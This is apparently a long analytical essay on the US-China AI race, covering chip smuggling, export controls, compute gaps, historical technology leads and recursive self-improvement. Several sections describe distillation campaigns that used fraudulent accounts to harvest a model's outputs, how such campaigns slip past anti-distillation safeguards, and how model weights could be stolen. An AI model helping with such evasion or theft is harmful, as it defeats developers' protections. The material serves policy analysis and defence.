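Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the computing power in the country. The estimate relies on indirect evidence, including indictments. In one case, according to dpa-AFX's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips*, American prosecutors say that the accused used hair dryers to move serial-number labels onto dummy servers to hide the fact that the real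 ones had gone to China.

Trade records offer a partial check on how many chips are smuggled into China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though countries' trade figures often disagree for legitimate reasons.

The best-known suspect is Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that runs data centres in Malaysia. It bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years and denies diverting any of them to China, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive.

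Until November, Chinese companies could use chips without smuggling them. They could legally rent as many as they liked in South-East Asia because the controls covered only where the chips went, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. IFP estimated that rented foreign chips could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later, Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. Singh also relays an unconfirmed social media post by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claiming that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Blackwell chips.

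These estimates cover different dates and use different methods, so combining them gives only a rough answer. But if a quarter of China's computing power is rented abroad and smugglers brought in a third of the rest, China got about half of it through gaps in the controls. Counting the rented chips would raise China's share of the world's AI computing power from 10% to about 13%. The United States would still have more than five times as much as China.

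Congress tried to deal with renting first. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), BIS doesn't treat cloud computing as an export, and the bill would let it license remote access directly. Senators from both parties sponsored a companion bill, but the Senate appears not to have voted on it. The November rule gets around the problem by regulating the chips instead, including those already in a data centre if their use changes.

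Enforcement also depends on the government's willingness. dpa-AFX reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused the Commerce Department of holding up tighter controls, and that Commerce, in an unusual note, had credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with drafting the November rule. President Trump defended his commerce secretary, saying the secretary hadn't wanted to worsen relations with China.

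### Do the controls help Huawei?

Critics of the controls argue that they have backfired by forcing China to build its own chip industry. Huawei's sales offer some support for this. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* estimates that Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips rose almost fourteenfold between the third quarter of 2023 and the end of 2025, to $4.73 billion. The Financial Times gave a lower figure, $7.5 billion for all of 2025, and reported that Huawei expected $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). TrendForce expects domestic chips to take nearly 90% of China's high-end market in 2026.

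But a 90% market share is less impressive when the main competitor is absent. The test of the controls is how much computing power China would have without them. If Nvidia still sold 15% of its output to China, as it roughly did when it could sell its weaker chips there, China would get about 3.4 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia in 2026, four times what Huawei makes. Huawei would probably sell less, but Chinese AI companies would have far more computing power.

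The objection also lumps together two kinds of control. A ban on selling chips to China gives Huawei more customers, while a ban on selling chipmaking machines limits how many chips Huawei can supply. IFP argues that the limit on supply matters more, because Huawei already can't meet demand. It adds that Beijing would steer Chinese buyers towards domestic chips whatever Washington did. Beijing's treatment of the H20 and the H200 fits that prediction rather well, although a critic could reply that Beijing learned from the American bans not to rely on Nvidia.

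Chinese executives have said different things to different audiences. Geopolitechs reported that in August 2025 a Huawei executive claimed domestic firms had largely overcome the American curbs. Executives at Chinese AI companies, who have to use the chips, have complained of shortages. DeepSeek said in April 2026 that it had optimised its V4 model for Huawei's chips, and Reuters reported that DeepSeek had used them for some of the training. Training has several stages, and Cunningham points out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that Huawei didn't specify which one. The first stage, in which a model learns from trillions of words or word fragments, needs by far the most compute. If Huawei's chips had handled all of that stage, Huawei would have had good reason to say so.

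The critics' best argument is that the controls could strengthen China's chip industry in the longer term. Nvidia's software is good partly because the world's best AI companies have spent years finding its faults. Now that Chinese companies have to use Huawei's chips, they will find the faults in Huawei's software and help to fix them. Epoch AI thinks this could make Huawei competitive sooner than its hardware plans suggest. If the controls leave China with less compute this decade but a stronger chip industry in the next, they would suit someone who expects transformative AI by 2028, as Anthropic does, much better than someone who expects it in 2040.

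### Electricity and talent

Some people think electricity will matter more than chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will need 9 gigawatts, about the output of nine large nuclear reactors. A commenter in the forum thread *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* gave China a serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030, because by then it might have its own extreme ultraviolet machines, while American companies would face power shortages that China wouldn't. China can already use cheap power to make up for inefficient chips by running more of them. But it still has to get the chips, so for the next few years its spare electricity helps it less than it seems. A power shortage in the United States would be more serious, because it would idle chips that American companies had already bought.

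Talent is harder to measure. China's models trail America's by about seven months, although China has roughly a seventh of America's computing power, which suggests that its researchers are very good at using what they have, at copying, or at both. The shortage of chips has probably helped. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* credits it with pushing Chinese companies towards more efficient ways of serving their models, such as handling many users' requests in one large batch. American companies can adopt these methods once they read about them, and they have more chips.

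## How followers catch up by copying

Chinese companies have stayed about seven months behind the American frontier with a small fraction of the computing power. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP) that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. America's total stock of AI chips is only five to seven times as large as China's. But as the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* points out, those stocks are spread across many companies and uses, so they are a poor measure of what one laboratory can train.

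A 16-fold advantage in compute is worth only seven months, partly because AI progresses so quickly. Another reason is fast-following, which covers every way in which a follower can advance with fewer resources because someone else is ahead.

### What a follower can copy

Distillation, which means training a model to imitate another model's answers, gets the most attention. It has become more valuable because American companies now use more than half of their computing power for methods related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a hard problem many times, and the training algorithm strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, the leader has to run all thousand, while a follower can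 ask the finished model once and train its own model on the answer.

DeepSeek showed how well copying can work by training a small model on 800,000 examples that its own most powerful model had written. The small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

Besides supplying answers, a stronger model can clean errors out of training data and grade another model's work, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Grading matters most for long tasks. A simple program can check a sum, but it takes a very good model to judge whether another model has correctly rewritten a large piece of software in a different programming language.

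A follower also learns from published papers, gossip and people who change jobs. Sometimes it's enough to know that something can be done. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several companies released their own within months. DeepSeek's, called R1, took perhaps a tenth as much compute to train as o1, though the figure for o1 is a guess.

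Followers also learn what to work on from the leader's products. A source cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* said DeepSeek would probably be building self-driving cars if OpenAI hadn't launched ChatGPT.

Training data gets cheaper with time too. American companies pay a premium for new datasets and reinforcement learning environments, simulated workplaces or sets of problems where a model can practise. ChinaTalk says that suppliers often sell the same material more widely a few months later for far less. If a follower can buy this material at a tenth of the price, it can give its models the same training for much less money. This requires neither fraud nor espionage, so American companies would have trouble stopping it without buying exclusive rights.

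Theft would be the most complete form of copying. A company that stole a frontier model's weights could run the model at once if it had enough chips, whereas a company that distils the model gets an imitation and still has to pay for training. Chinese companies could also steal research secrets, such as the details of a training method. CNAS lists industrial espionage among the ways Beijing and Chinese developers try to overcome the chip controls, but there is much less public evidence of it than of distillation.

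### What the American companies have reported

The most detailed accusation is in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), which says three Chinese firms used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic says it identified the firms from technical details of the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running, and saw the firm move nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

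The alleged campaigns then grew. In a June letter to two senators, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks to Alibaba, according to Kundu's *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*. In September Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, according to ChinaTalk. Hindustan Times puts the total for five Chinese firms at more than 180 million in five months. The June and September counts may overlap.

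These counts all come from Anthropic, which wants Congress to make industrial-scale distillation illegal. OpenAI also told a House committee in February that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Google has described similar activity without naming the companies behind it. The White House has said that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on data obtained illicitly from American laboratories, as Chris McGuire noted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

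Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. It told China's *National Business Daily* in July that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot's own engineers could be responsible for most of K3's performance even if the company also sent Claude millions of questions.

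Some evidence comes from China itself. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) found that Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 describe how distillation takes place, including unauthorised distillation. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned the company's AI division from distilling anyone else's models, which suggests that some people there had been tempted to do so.

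It is harder to show how much distillation helped. CNAS argues that well-funded firms in a highly competitive market wouldn't run such large campaigns unless they were worth the cost. But querying a chatbot costs much less than training a frontier model, so even a modest benefit could justify the campaigns.

CNAS also overstates the volume of data. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). CNAS says that even split among the three firms, this would exceed "by orders of magnitude" the 6.4 billion tokens that DeepSeek is thought to have used to train R1 to imitate good answers, but a third of Lambert's total is only 8 to 21 times as much. The firms' shares were also very unequal. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to less than 4 billion tokens at Lambert's rate, so the campaign Anthropic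 disclosed can't account for much of DeepSeek's progress unless those tokens were unusually valuable.

Lambert thinks the alleged campaigns had a "very mixed" effect. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he says that distillation can help a company catch up much more quickly, but that most of it is rather benign work such as refining existing data. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) goes further, arguing that a frontier model's answers help a new model start to reason but are not the main driver of Chinese progress.

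A proper test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS acknowledges that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and need data that no outside analyst has.

### What 16 times the compute is worth

IFP tried to estimate the effect indirectly. According to ChinaTalk, it used the historical relationship between compute and AI capabilities to estimate that a 16-fold compute advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. It then used the limited evidence on distillation, including DeepSeek's experiments with R1, to estimate that distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months. That leaves about 6.5 months, close to the lead measured in the tests.

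A simple formula helps to explain why such a large advantage is worth only about a year:

lead in years = ln(compute ratio) / ln(yearly growth of effective compute)

Effective compute is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the best training methods. If it grows tenfold a year, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute can do today what the leader could do a year ago, so a tenfold advantage gives the leader a one-year lead. If companies use five times as much compute each year and training efficiency triples, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. A 16-fold advantage then gives a lead of ln 16 / ln 15 = 2.77 / 2.71 = 1.02 years, or about 12 months.

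This formula is an illustration and not IFP's own model, but the two roughly agree. IFP's 13 months would follow from growth of about 13 times a year. Other assumptions give quite different leads, in months:

| Compute ratio | Growth of 15 times a year | Growth of 10 times a year | Growth of 4 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 8 | 14 |
| 10 | 10 | 12 | 20 |
| 16 | 12 | 14 | 24 |

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, which fits the slower growth rates in the table.

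The first row fits poorly with IFP's conclusion. If the true compute ratio were five, compute alone would explain a seven-month lead, without any contribution from distillation. IFP's ratio is the better one to use because models are trained by laboratories rather than countries. But estimates of Chinese compute are so uncertain that the match between IFP's result and the observed gap only weakly supports its conclusion.

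The formula also assumes that both sides have the same training methods at the same time. But Chinese companies learn some of these methods from American ones, so the 13 months probably doesn't measure how far behind they would be without copying. ChinaTalk also suspects that fast-following as a whole narrows the gap by more than the 6.5 months IFP attributes to distillation, and would add about two months to the American lead to account for unreleased models.

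Saif Khan, a former US official who runs the Center for Technology and Statecraft, estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls* describes his centre as affiliated with IFP, so his estimate may not be independent support for IFP.

Published conversions between compute and months of lead don't always agree either. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, which covers the November 2026 rule on rented chips, says these chips provide a third of the compute China can use to train its most advanced models. With growth of 15 times a year, losing a third of its compute would set a follower back by less than two months, and it would have to lose about three-quarters to fall back six. The six-month estimate may allow for chips that Chinese companies would have rented later, but the difference is a reason not to treat any of these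 numbers as precise.

### How much of the progress is home-grown

Epoch AI's essay discusses whether laboratories with a tenth of the leader's compute can make up the difference. They might invent better methods, copy the leader's methods, or train on its models' answers. Any of these would narrow the gap only if it helped the laboratory with less compute more than it helped the leader.

Chinese companies have invented techniques such as DeepSeek's Multi-head Latent Attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while generating text. A shortage of chips may also push researchers to take risks that a richer company would avoid. But researchers need compute to test ideas, and AI companies use most of theirs for experiments. American companies also pay junior researchers more, roughly $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI therefore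 doubts that companies with less money and compute will innovate faster.

Chinese engineers deserve some of the credit for the country's progress, but their work doesn't explain why the gap is so small. American companies can also use DeepSeek's published method, and if both sides become twice as efficient, a tenfold gap in compute remains tenfold.

Leaders and followers can also copy each other's ideas, but copying takes time. Even a company that understood a new American method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep advancing in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so they clearly aren't copying everything.

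Epoch AI finds distillation the most convincing of the three explanations. It thinks distillation might let a company reach broadly similar abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. The evidence is patchy. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, the savings were enormous in mathematics but much smaller on graduate-level science questions. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one part of its training.

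This estimate is closer to IFP's than it looks. If a 16-fold compute advantage is worth 13 months, recovering half of that time is like having four times as much compute. Both estimates therefore suggest that distillation provides a several-fold gain, which would leave Chinese companies behind but much closer than their chips alone would allow.

A follower can't easily overtake the leader by copying. According to the Chinese outlet LatePost, this was one of Zhang's reasons for ByteDance's ban. He argued that distillation only reproduces what Claude can already do, so a company that relies on it can keep closing the gap but will struggle to get ahead. But a follower can cause trouble for the Western strategy without overtaking, because the strategy needs a lead big enough that the leader can give up some of it to work on safety.

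### Whether American companies can stop it

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for signs that a customer is harvesting answers. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. OpenAI says testers' success rate at recovering its models' hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Both companies are assessing their own defences, though Anthropic admits that attackers will find ways around them. Hindustan Times reports that the measures might cost Anthropic 5 to 7% of its revenue.

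A 90% cut to the 180 million exchanges in Anthropic's September report would leave 18 million, slightly more than Anthropic disclosed in February. A 99% cut would leave 1.8 million, or 17 to 45 billion tokens at Lambert's rate. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens can be enough to distil R1. Copying the wider abilities of a 2026 frontier model presumably takes more, but even a 99% cut may leave a determined company with enough data.

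Some skills are also harder to protect than others. A company can hide how its model solved a mathematics problem and show only the answer. But when a customer asks the model to write software, the company has to hand over the code, and the customer usually sees the actions the model took to write it. A follower can run the code to check that it works and then train on it. According to Anthropic, MiniMax and Alibaba both concentrated on coding. Coding is the skill that matters most if AI models are to help build their successors.

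Two other problems are outside any one laboratory's control. Customers can use American models through cloud companies such as Amazon, which promises not to share their questions or the models' answers with the developer. Once one Chinese company has distilled an American model and published the result, every other Chinese company can learn from it without querying the American model.

Still, there are signs that the new safeguards have worked. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but hadn't released it by late that month. According to The Business Times, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. Washington's rule on rented chips took effect only on 19 November, too late to explain much of the delay. But the source was anonymous, and a model with about 3 trillion parameters could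 easily be late for ordinary reasons.

Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the safeguards to have an effect sooner than the chip rule. Companies use distilled data mostly in the later stages of training, when they update an existing model, while a new flagship starts with a huge training run that needs chips. If Chan is right, the safeguards could slow the next few Chinese updates but have little effect on the generation after that.

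Protecting the weights is a separate problem. RAND, an American research organisation, set out five levels of security in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professional hackers looking for an easy target, and level 3 criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. Level 4 should withstand the routine operations of the most capable state hackers, and level 5 their top-priority operations. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced protections that roughly correspond to level 3, and said they weren't designed to stop the most sophisticated state attackers. No American AI company is publicly known to have reached level 5.

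American companies should therefore assume that Chinese intelligence agencies could steal a model if they wanted it enough. A theft could erase the lead in models in a day. It wouldn't erase the lead in chips, and the thieves would still need chips to run the stolen model widely and train a better one. Safeguards against distillation don't reduce the danger of theft, and they give a rival more reason to steal a model because they block a cheaper way to copy it.

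## How long technological leads last

Espionage helped the Soviet Union end the American monopoly on the atomic bomb after four years. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. The first Soviet bomb was a close copy of the American design, which Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, had given to the Soviets. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* cites this monopoly as a reason to expect that rivals will replicate advanced AI too.

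But besides the design, the Soviet Union had to find uranium and build reactors to make plutonium, and its first production reactor didn't start until June 1948. Historians usually credit the spies with saving a year or two. A country that stole an AI model would likewise still need chips.

The lead in hydrogen bombs was shorter, and as with AI models, its length depends on what one counts. In November 1952 the United States exploded the first two-stage device, in which a fission bomb ignites a much larger fusion reaction. The Soviet Union did the same three years later, using a design its physicists had largely worked out themselves. But the 1952 device weighed more than 70 tonnes and was useless as a weapon. The lead was about 20 months if counted from March 1954, when the United States first tested a practical version.

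### Why stealth fighters took longer

Some leads last much longer. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, compared two attempts to copy a rival's best weapon. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made earlier ones obsolete, and Germany had an equivalent within three years. The American F-22 stealth fighter entered service in 2005. China's J-20 didn't follow until 2017, even though China could buy parts on world markets and relied heavily on cyber-espionage.

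| Technology | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreadnought battleship | Britain, 1906 | Germany, 1909 | 3 years |
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4 years |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 3 years |
| Advanced stealth fighter | United States, 2005 | China, 2017 | More than 11 years |

Gilli and Gilli argue that copying is cheaper than inventing only if the follower already has the industry to use what it copies and the leader's know-how spreads easily. Both conditions held for battleships. Japan's navy sailed mostly British-made warships in 1905, and by 1913 Japan had commissioned two warships that were faster and heavier than Britain's.

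Combat aircraft have become far more complicated. They had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of code, and the F-35 of 2015 on 5.6 million. An error of a tenth of a millimetre can matter in a jet engine. The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) adds that even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. China has worked for years to make its own military jet engines, with "mixed success", according to Holderness, Velazquez and colleagues in *Powering Proliferation*.

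Much of the knowledge behind such machines is tacit, meaning that engineers learn it through practice and can't fully write it down. Former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen", in a line quoted by War on the Rocks.

The comparison is imperfect because Germany in 1906 was already one of the world's great industrial powers, while China was still poor when it began work on stealth fighters. China's weaker starting point, rather than the technology, probably explains part of its longer delay. Robert Farley also objected in The Diplomat (2019) that many important weapons, such as cruise missiles, are much easier to master than a stealth fighter.

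### AI models spread faster than AI chips

AI models are easier to copy than any of these weapons. Someone who stole a model's weights would have the finished product, without needing the kind of factory it takes to build a jet engine from stolen plans. Followers can also distil a model without stealing it, by training their own model on its outputs.

Training a frontier model involves tacit knowledge, such as how to keep a huge training run from failing and which experiments are worth running. This knowledge moves when researchers change jobs, and so far the United States has kept most of them. Qian cites a study of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at one in 2025. This retention slows Chinese companies down, but their models are only six to seven months behind.

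Chipmaking is more like building jet engines. It depends on machines that only a few companies can make and on engineers who have spent years learning to reduce defects. TSMC began mass production with extreme ultraviolet machines in 2019. If Epoch AI is right that China won't produce its own machines of this kind until after 2030, the lead in them will have lasted at least 11 years, about as long as the lead in stealth fighters.

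But a Chinese company can smuggle or rent Nvidia chips without knowing how to make them. The United States could therefore stay a decade ahead in chipmaking and still lose much of its advantage in computing power if it enforces export controls poorly or decides to sell China the chips.

### Invention and diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks governments pay too much attention to who invents a technology first. He argues in *The Innovation Fallacy* (2024) that diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy, matters more. His theory concerns general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computers, which have uses in almost every industry and take decades to reach them all.

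Ding draws on three industrial revolutions. According to UBS's summary, Britain led early in steam power but later lost ground to the United States and Germany. In the late 19th century, German companies led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the largest industrial power by spreading machine tools and standard parts through many industries. In the 1980s, Japanese companies dominated memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected Japan to overtake them. Ding argues that the United States stayed ahead because it brought computers into more of its economy. It did so partly by training large numbers of ordinary engineers, who adapt a technology to the needs of each business.

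Three revolutions are a small sample, and the outcome of the last one has other explanations. Japan's property bubble burst and its workforce began to shrink, which would have hurt its growth however well it had used computers. The theory is also about economic strength over decades, but a model that can break into a rival's power grid matters as soon as it is finished, even if no factory has adopted it.

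Ding told The Wire China that the United States is better than China at diffusing key technologies, and in EIG's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024) he called China "still very much a fast follower" in AI. People sometimes cite him for the opposite view, that China will win because it is better at putting technology to use.

### Who uses AI more

A November 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article, carried in Russian by the Azerbaijani news site Minval, agrees with Ding. It responds to former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd, who said in October that China was many steps ahead in applying AI. According to the article, American companies use cloud computing more than twice as often as Chinese ones, and the American market for business software is about ten times the size of China's. That makes adoption easier, because a company can often add AI to software it already uses.

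The article also describes reports that Chinese hospitals, state companies and local governments were rapidly adopting DeepSeek's model after the company's success in early 2025. Analysts later found that adoption was limited and that institutions mostly ran the model on stand-alone machines, unconnected to their other software. Some small hospitals had no system for collecting the data the model needed, whereas 95% of doctors in the United States use electronic medical records.

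This evidence is mostly about the conditions for adopting AI rather than adoption itself, and some of it is old. The article's international ranking of cloud services is from 2022, and its figures on research papers co-written by universities and companies cover 2015 to 2019. The article makes a good case that American companies will find AI easier to use, but a weaker one that they already use it more.

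Surveys of AI use don't settle the question. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that in a McKinsey survey from March 2025, 57% of respondents in North America and 56% in Greater China used AI, but 25% of Chinese respondents used it regularly for work, compared with 15% of North Americans. In November 2025, Microsoft estimated that 26.3% of working-age Americans used AI, compared with 15.4% of working-age Chinese. Even at Microsoft's rates, China would have more users, with about 150 million to the United States' 58 million. The share of people using AI is the better measure of how deeply it has spread through each economy, which is Ding's question, but the total number of users may matter more for how much data and practice companies get.

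Other observers think China is ahead or soon will be. The Council on Foreign Relations describes China's big internet platforms as an engine for deploying AI, and says Washington has a "deployment gap" to close. In May 2026, for instance, Alibaba released a service that lets customers run AI agents around the clock. In The Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the writer Dan Wang credits China with "better joined-up efforts" to integrate AI into its economy. He also cites a Stanford survey in which 84% of Chinese people were optimistic about AI, more than double the American share. Optimism should make adoption easier, but adoption also depends on digital infrastructure, such as electronic records in rural hospitals.

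It may be too early to test Ding's theory, which is about how adoption affects an economy. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said that AI hadn't affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. If most firms haven't yet gained anything measurable from AI, neither country can have gained much of an economic lead from it.

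### Cheap Chinese models abroad

China's position looks stronger abroad. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security argues that Beijing has won influence by offering cheap, accessible models across the developing world, according to Prime's *Китай обгоняет США в гонке ИИ за счет дешевых моделей, пишет Bloomberg*. He warns that if switching models becomes hard, the United States could keep the best technology and still lose influence over much of the world. Munga (2026) says in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* that African developers choose models for practical reasons such as cost and access. Asia Society notes that Chinese models were four of the six most used in April 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models.

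OpenRouter's rankings probably overstate China's share. The service makes switching easy and attracts developers who compare prices, and its rankings leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Among consumers, ChatGPT has more than twice as many weekly users as ByteDance's chatbot has monthly users, according to 80,000 Hours.

It is also unclear how much power an open-weight model gives the country that made it. A Kenyan company can run a Chinese model on its own servers without paying anyone in China, and replace it when a better one comes out, and Beijing can't switch it off. Remler's worry is more plausible for countries that also buy Chinese data centres and train their officials on Chinese software, since those are expensive to replace. He also cites research showing that censorship and political bias can remain in Chinese models even when users run them locally.

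The danger for the Western strategy is that American companies will have the best models but few customers in the countries whose support Washington wants. Selling cheaper American models would help win those customers, but a bigger lead at the frontier might not.

### Whether a lead in AI can compound

In the historical cases, the follower eventually got close. AI could turn out differently because AI models, unlike battleships, can help build better versions of their own technology, a process called recursive self-improvement. If models did enough of the research, a small lead could grow by itself.

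The loop begins when a model helps researchers find a more efficient way to train models. With the new method, the same chips produce a better model, which helps the researchers find the next method. But ideas tend to get harder to find, so each improvement takes more research than the last.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for a virus, to describe whether improvements in AI build on themselves. If the number is above one, each round of development amplifies an improvement, and if it is below one, the effect dies away. Fast progress doesn't prove that the number is above one, since more chips and researchers can also produce it. The number could also pass one before anyone noticed progress speeding up.

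Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists, express the condition for a self-sustaining acceleration as a product of three quantities:

return to research × effect of better models on research × effect of better methods on models > 1

They put the return to research at about 1, because training efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. This means 1% more research effort eventually makes training about 1% more efficient. They put the effect of better methods on models at about 6.5, so doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score. For the product to exceed one, the remaining quantity must be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra ECI point has to raise research effort by more than about 15%.

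Suppose a company doubles its training efficiency and its next model gains 4.5 points. If each point adds 15% to research effort, effort roughly doubles, which is enough to double efficiency again. If each point adds only 9%, effort rises by about half, and each efficiency gain is smaller than the last.

The economists roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. More recently, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive, which works out to 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points. The economists think the engineers very likely exaggerated. With a twofold gain, the top of the range in a survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, the figure would be about 4%. The economists conclude that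 the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

That conclusion is fragile. The economists assume that training efficiency triples every year, but they also list an estimate that it grows tenfold. With tenfold growth and everything else unchanged, the return to research rises to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, below their estimate of 9%. Faster growth in research effort would push the threshold back up, and there are signs that effort is growing faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

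In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors say they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration". They also explain that companies' announcements on this subject are confusing because some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any help AI gives to AI research, which has existed for years, while others reserve it for AI that builds its successor without people.

By Anthropic's own account, AI's role in its work has grown quickly. The company's *When AI builds itself* describes how employees first wrote their own code, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and by 2025 had agents that sometimes wrote entire files. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. But the company had seen no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

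Those two results are consistent. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the other 74% as fast as before, all the work would get done only 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, Claude would have to do half the work instantly.

### What could stop the loop

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly clears the lowest branches, and then progress depends on whether it can reach the higher ones. AI has been most useful for problems where a computer can check the answer, such as making a program run faster. It may be less useful for deciding what to research next.

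Even a large improvement in one part of training can have a limited effect. If two stages of training each use half the compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one stage by a factor of 100, the total falls by only about half. Nearly all the remaining compute then goes to the stage that AI can't improve. Cunningham and colleagues expect such bottlenecks to produce "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up for a while and then slows again.

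Models can also suggest more ideas than a company has chips to test. Some training methods seem to work best at very large scale, so a company couldn't improve its models indefinitely with better methods alone. The loop of AI improving AI would therefore be weaker than the simplest account implies. But the need for scale would also help protect the American lead, because a Chinese company that copied those methods would have fewer chips and get less out of them.

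How long a lead lasts also depends on how much faster an American company would improve. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart. He thinks this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when both have equally good models, because running twice as many experiments doesn't produce twice as many discoveries. If neither side copied the other, that difference would add almost six months to the American lead every year.

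The lead hasn't grown like that, even though American companies have had more compute for years. The main reason is probably that others copy them. Recursive self-improvement would change this only if American companies improved their models faster than others could copy them, or kept the new methods secret.

### When a lead would be decisive

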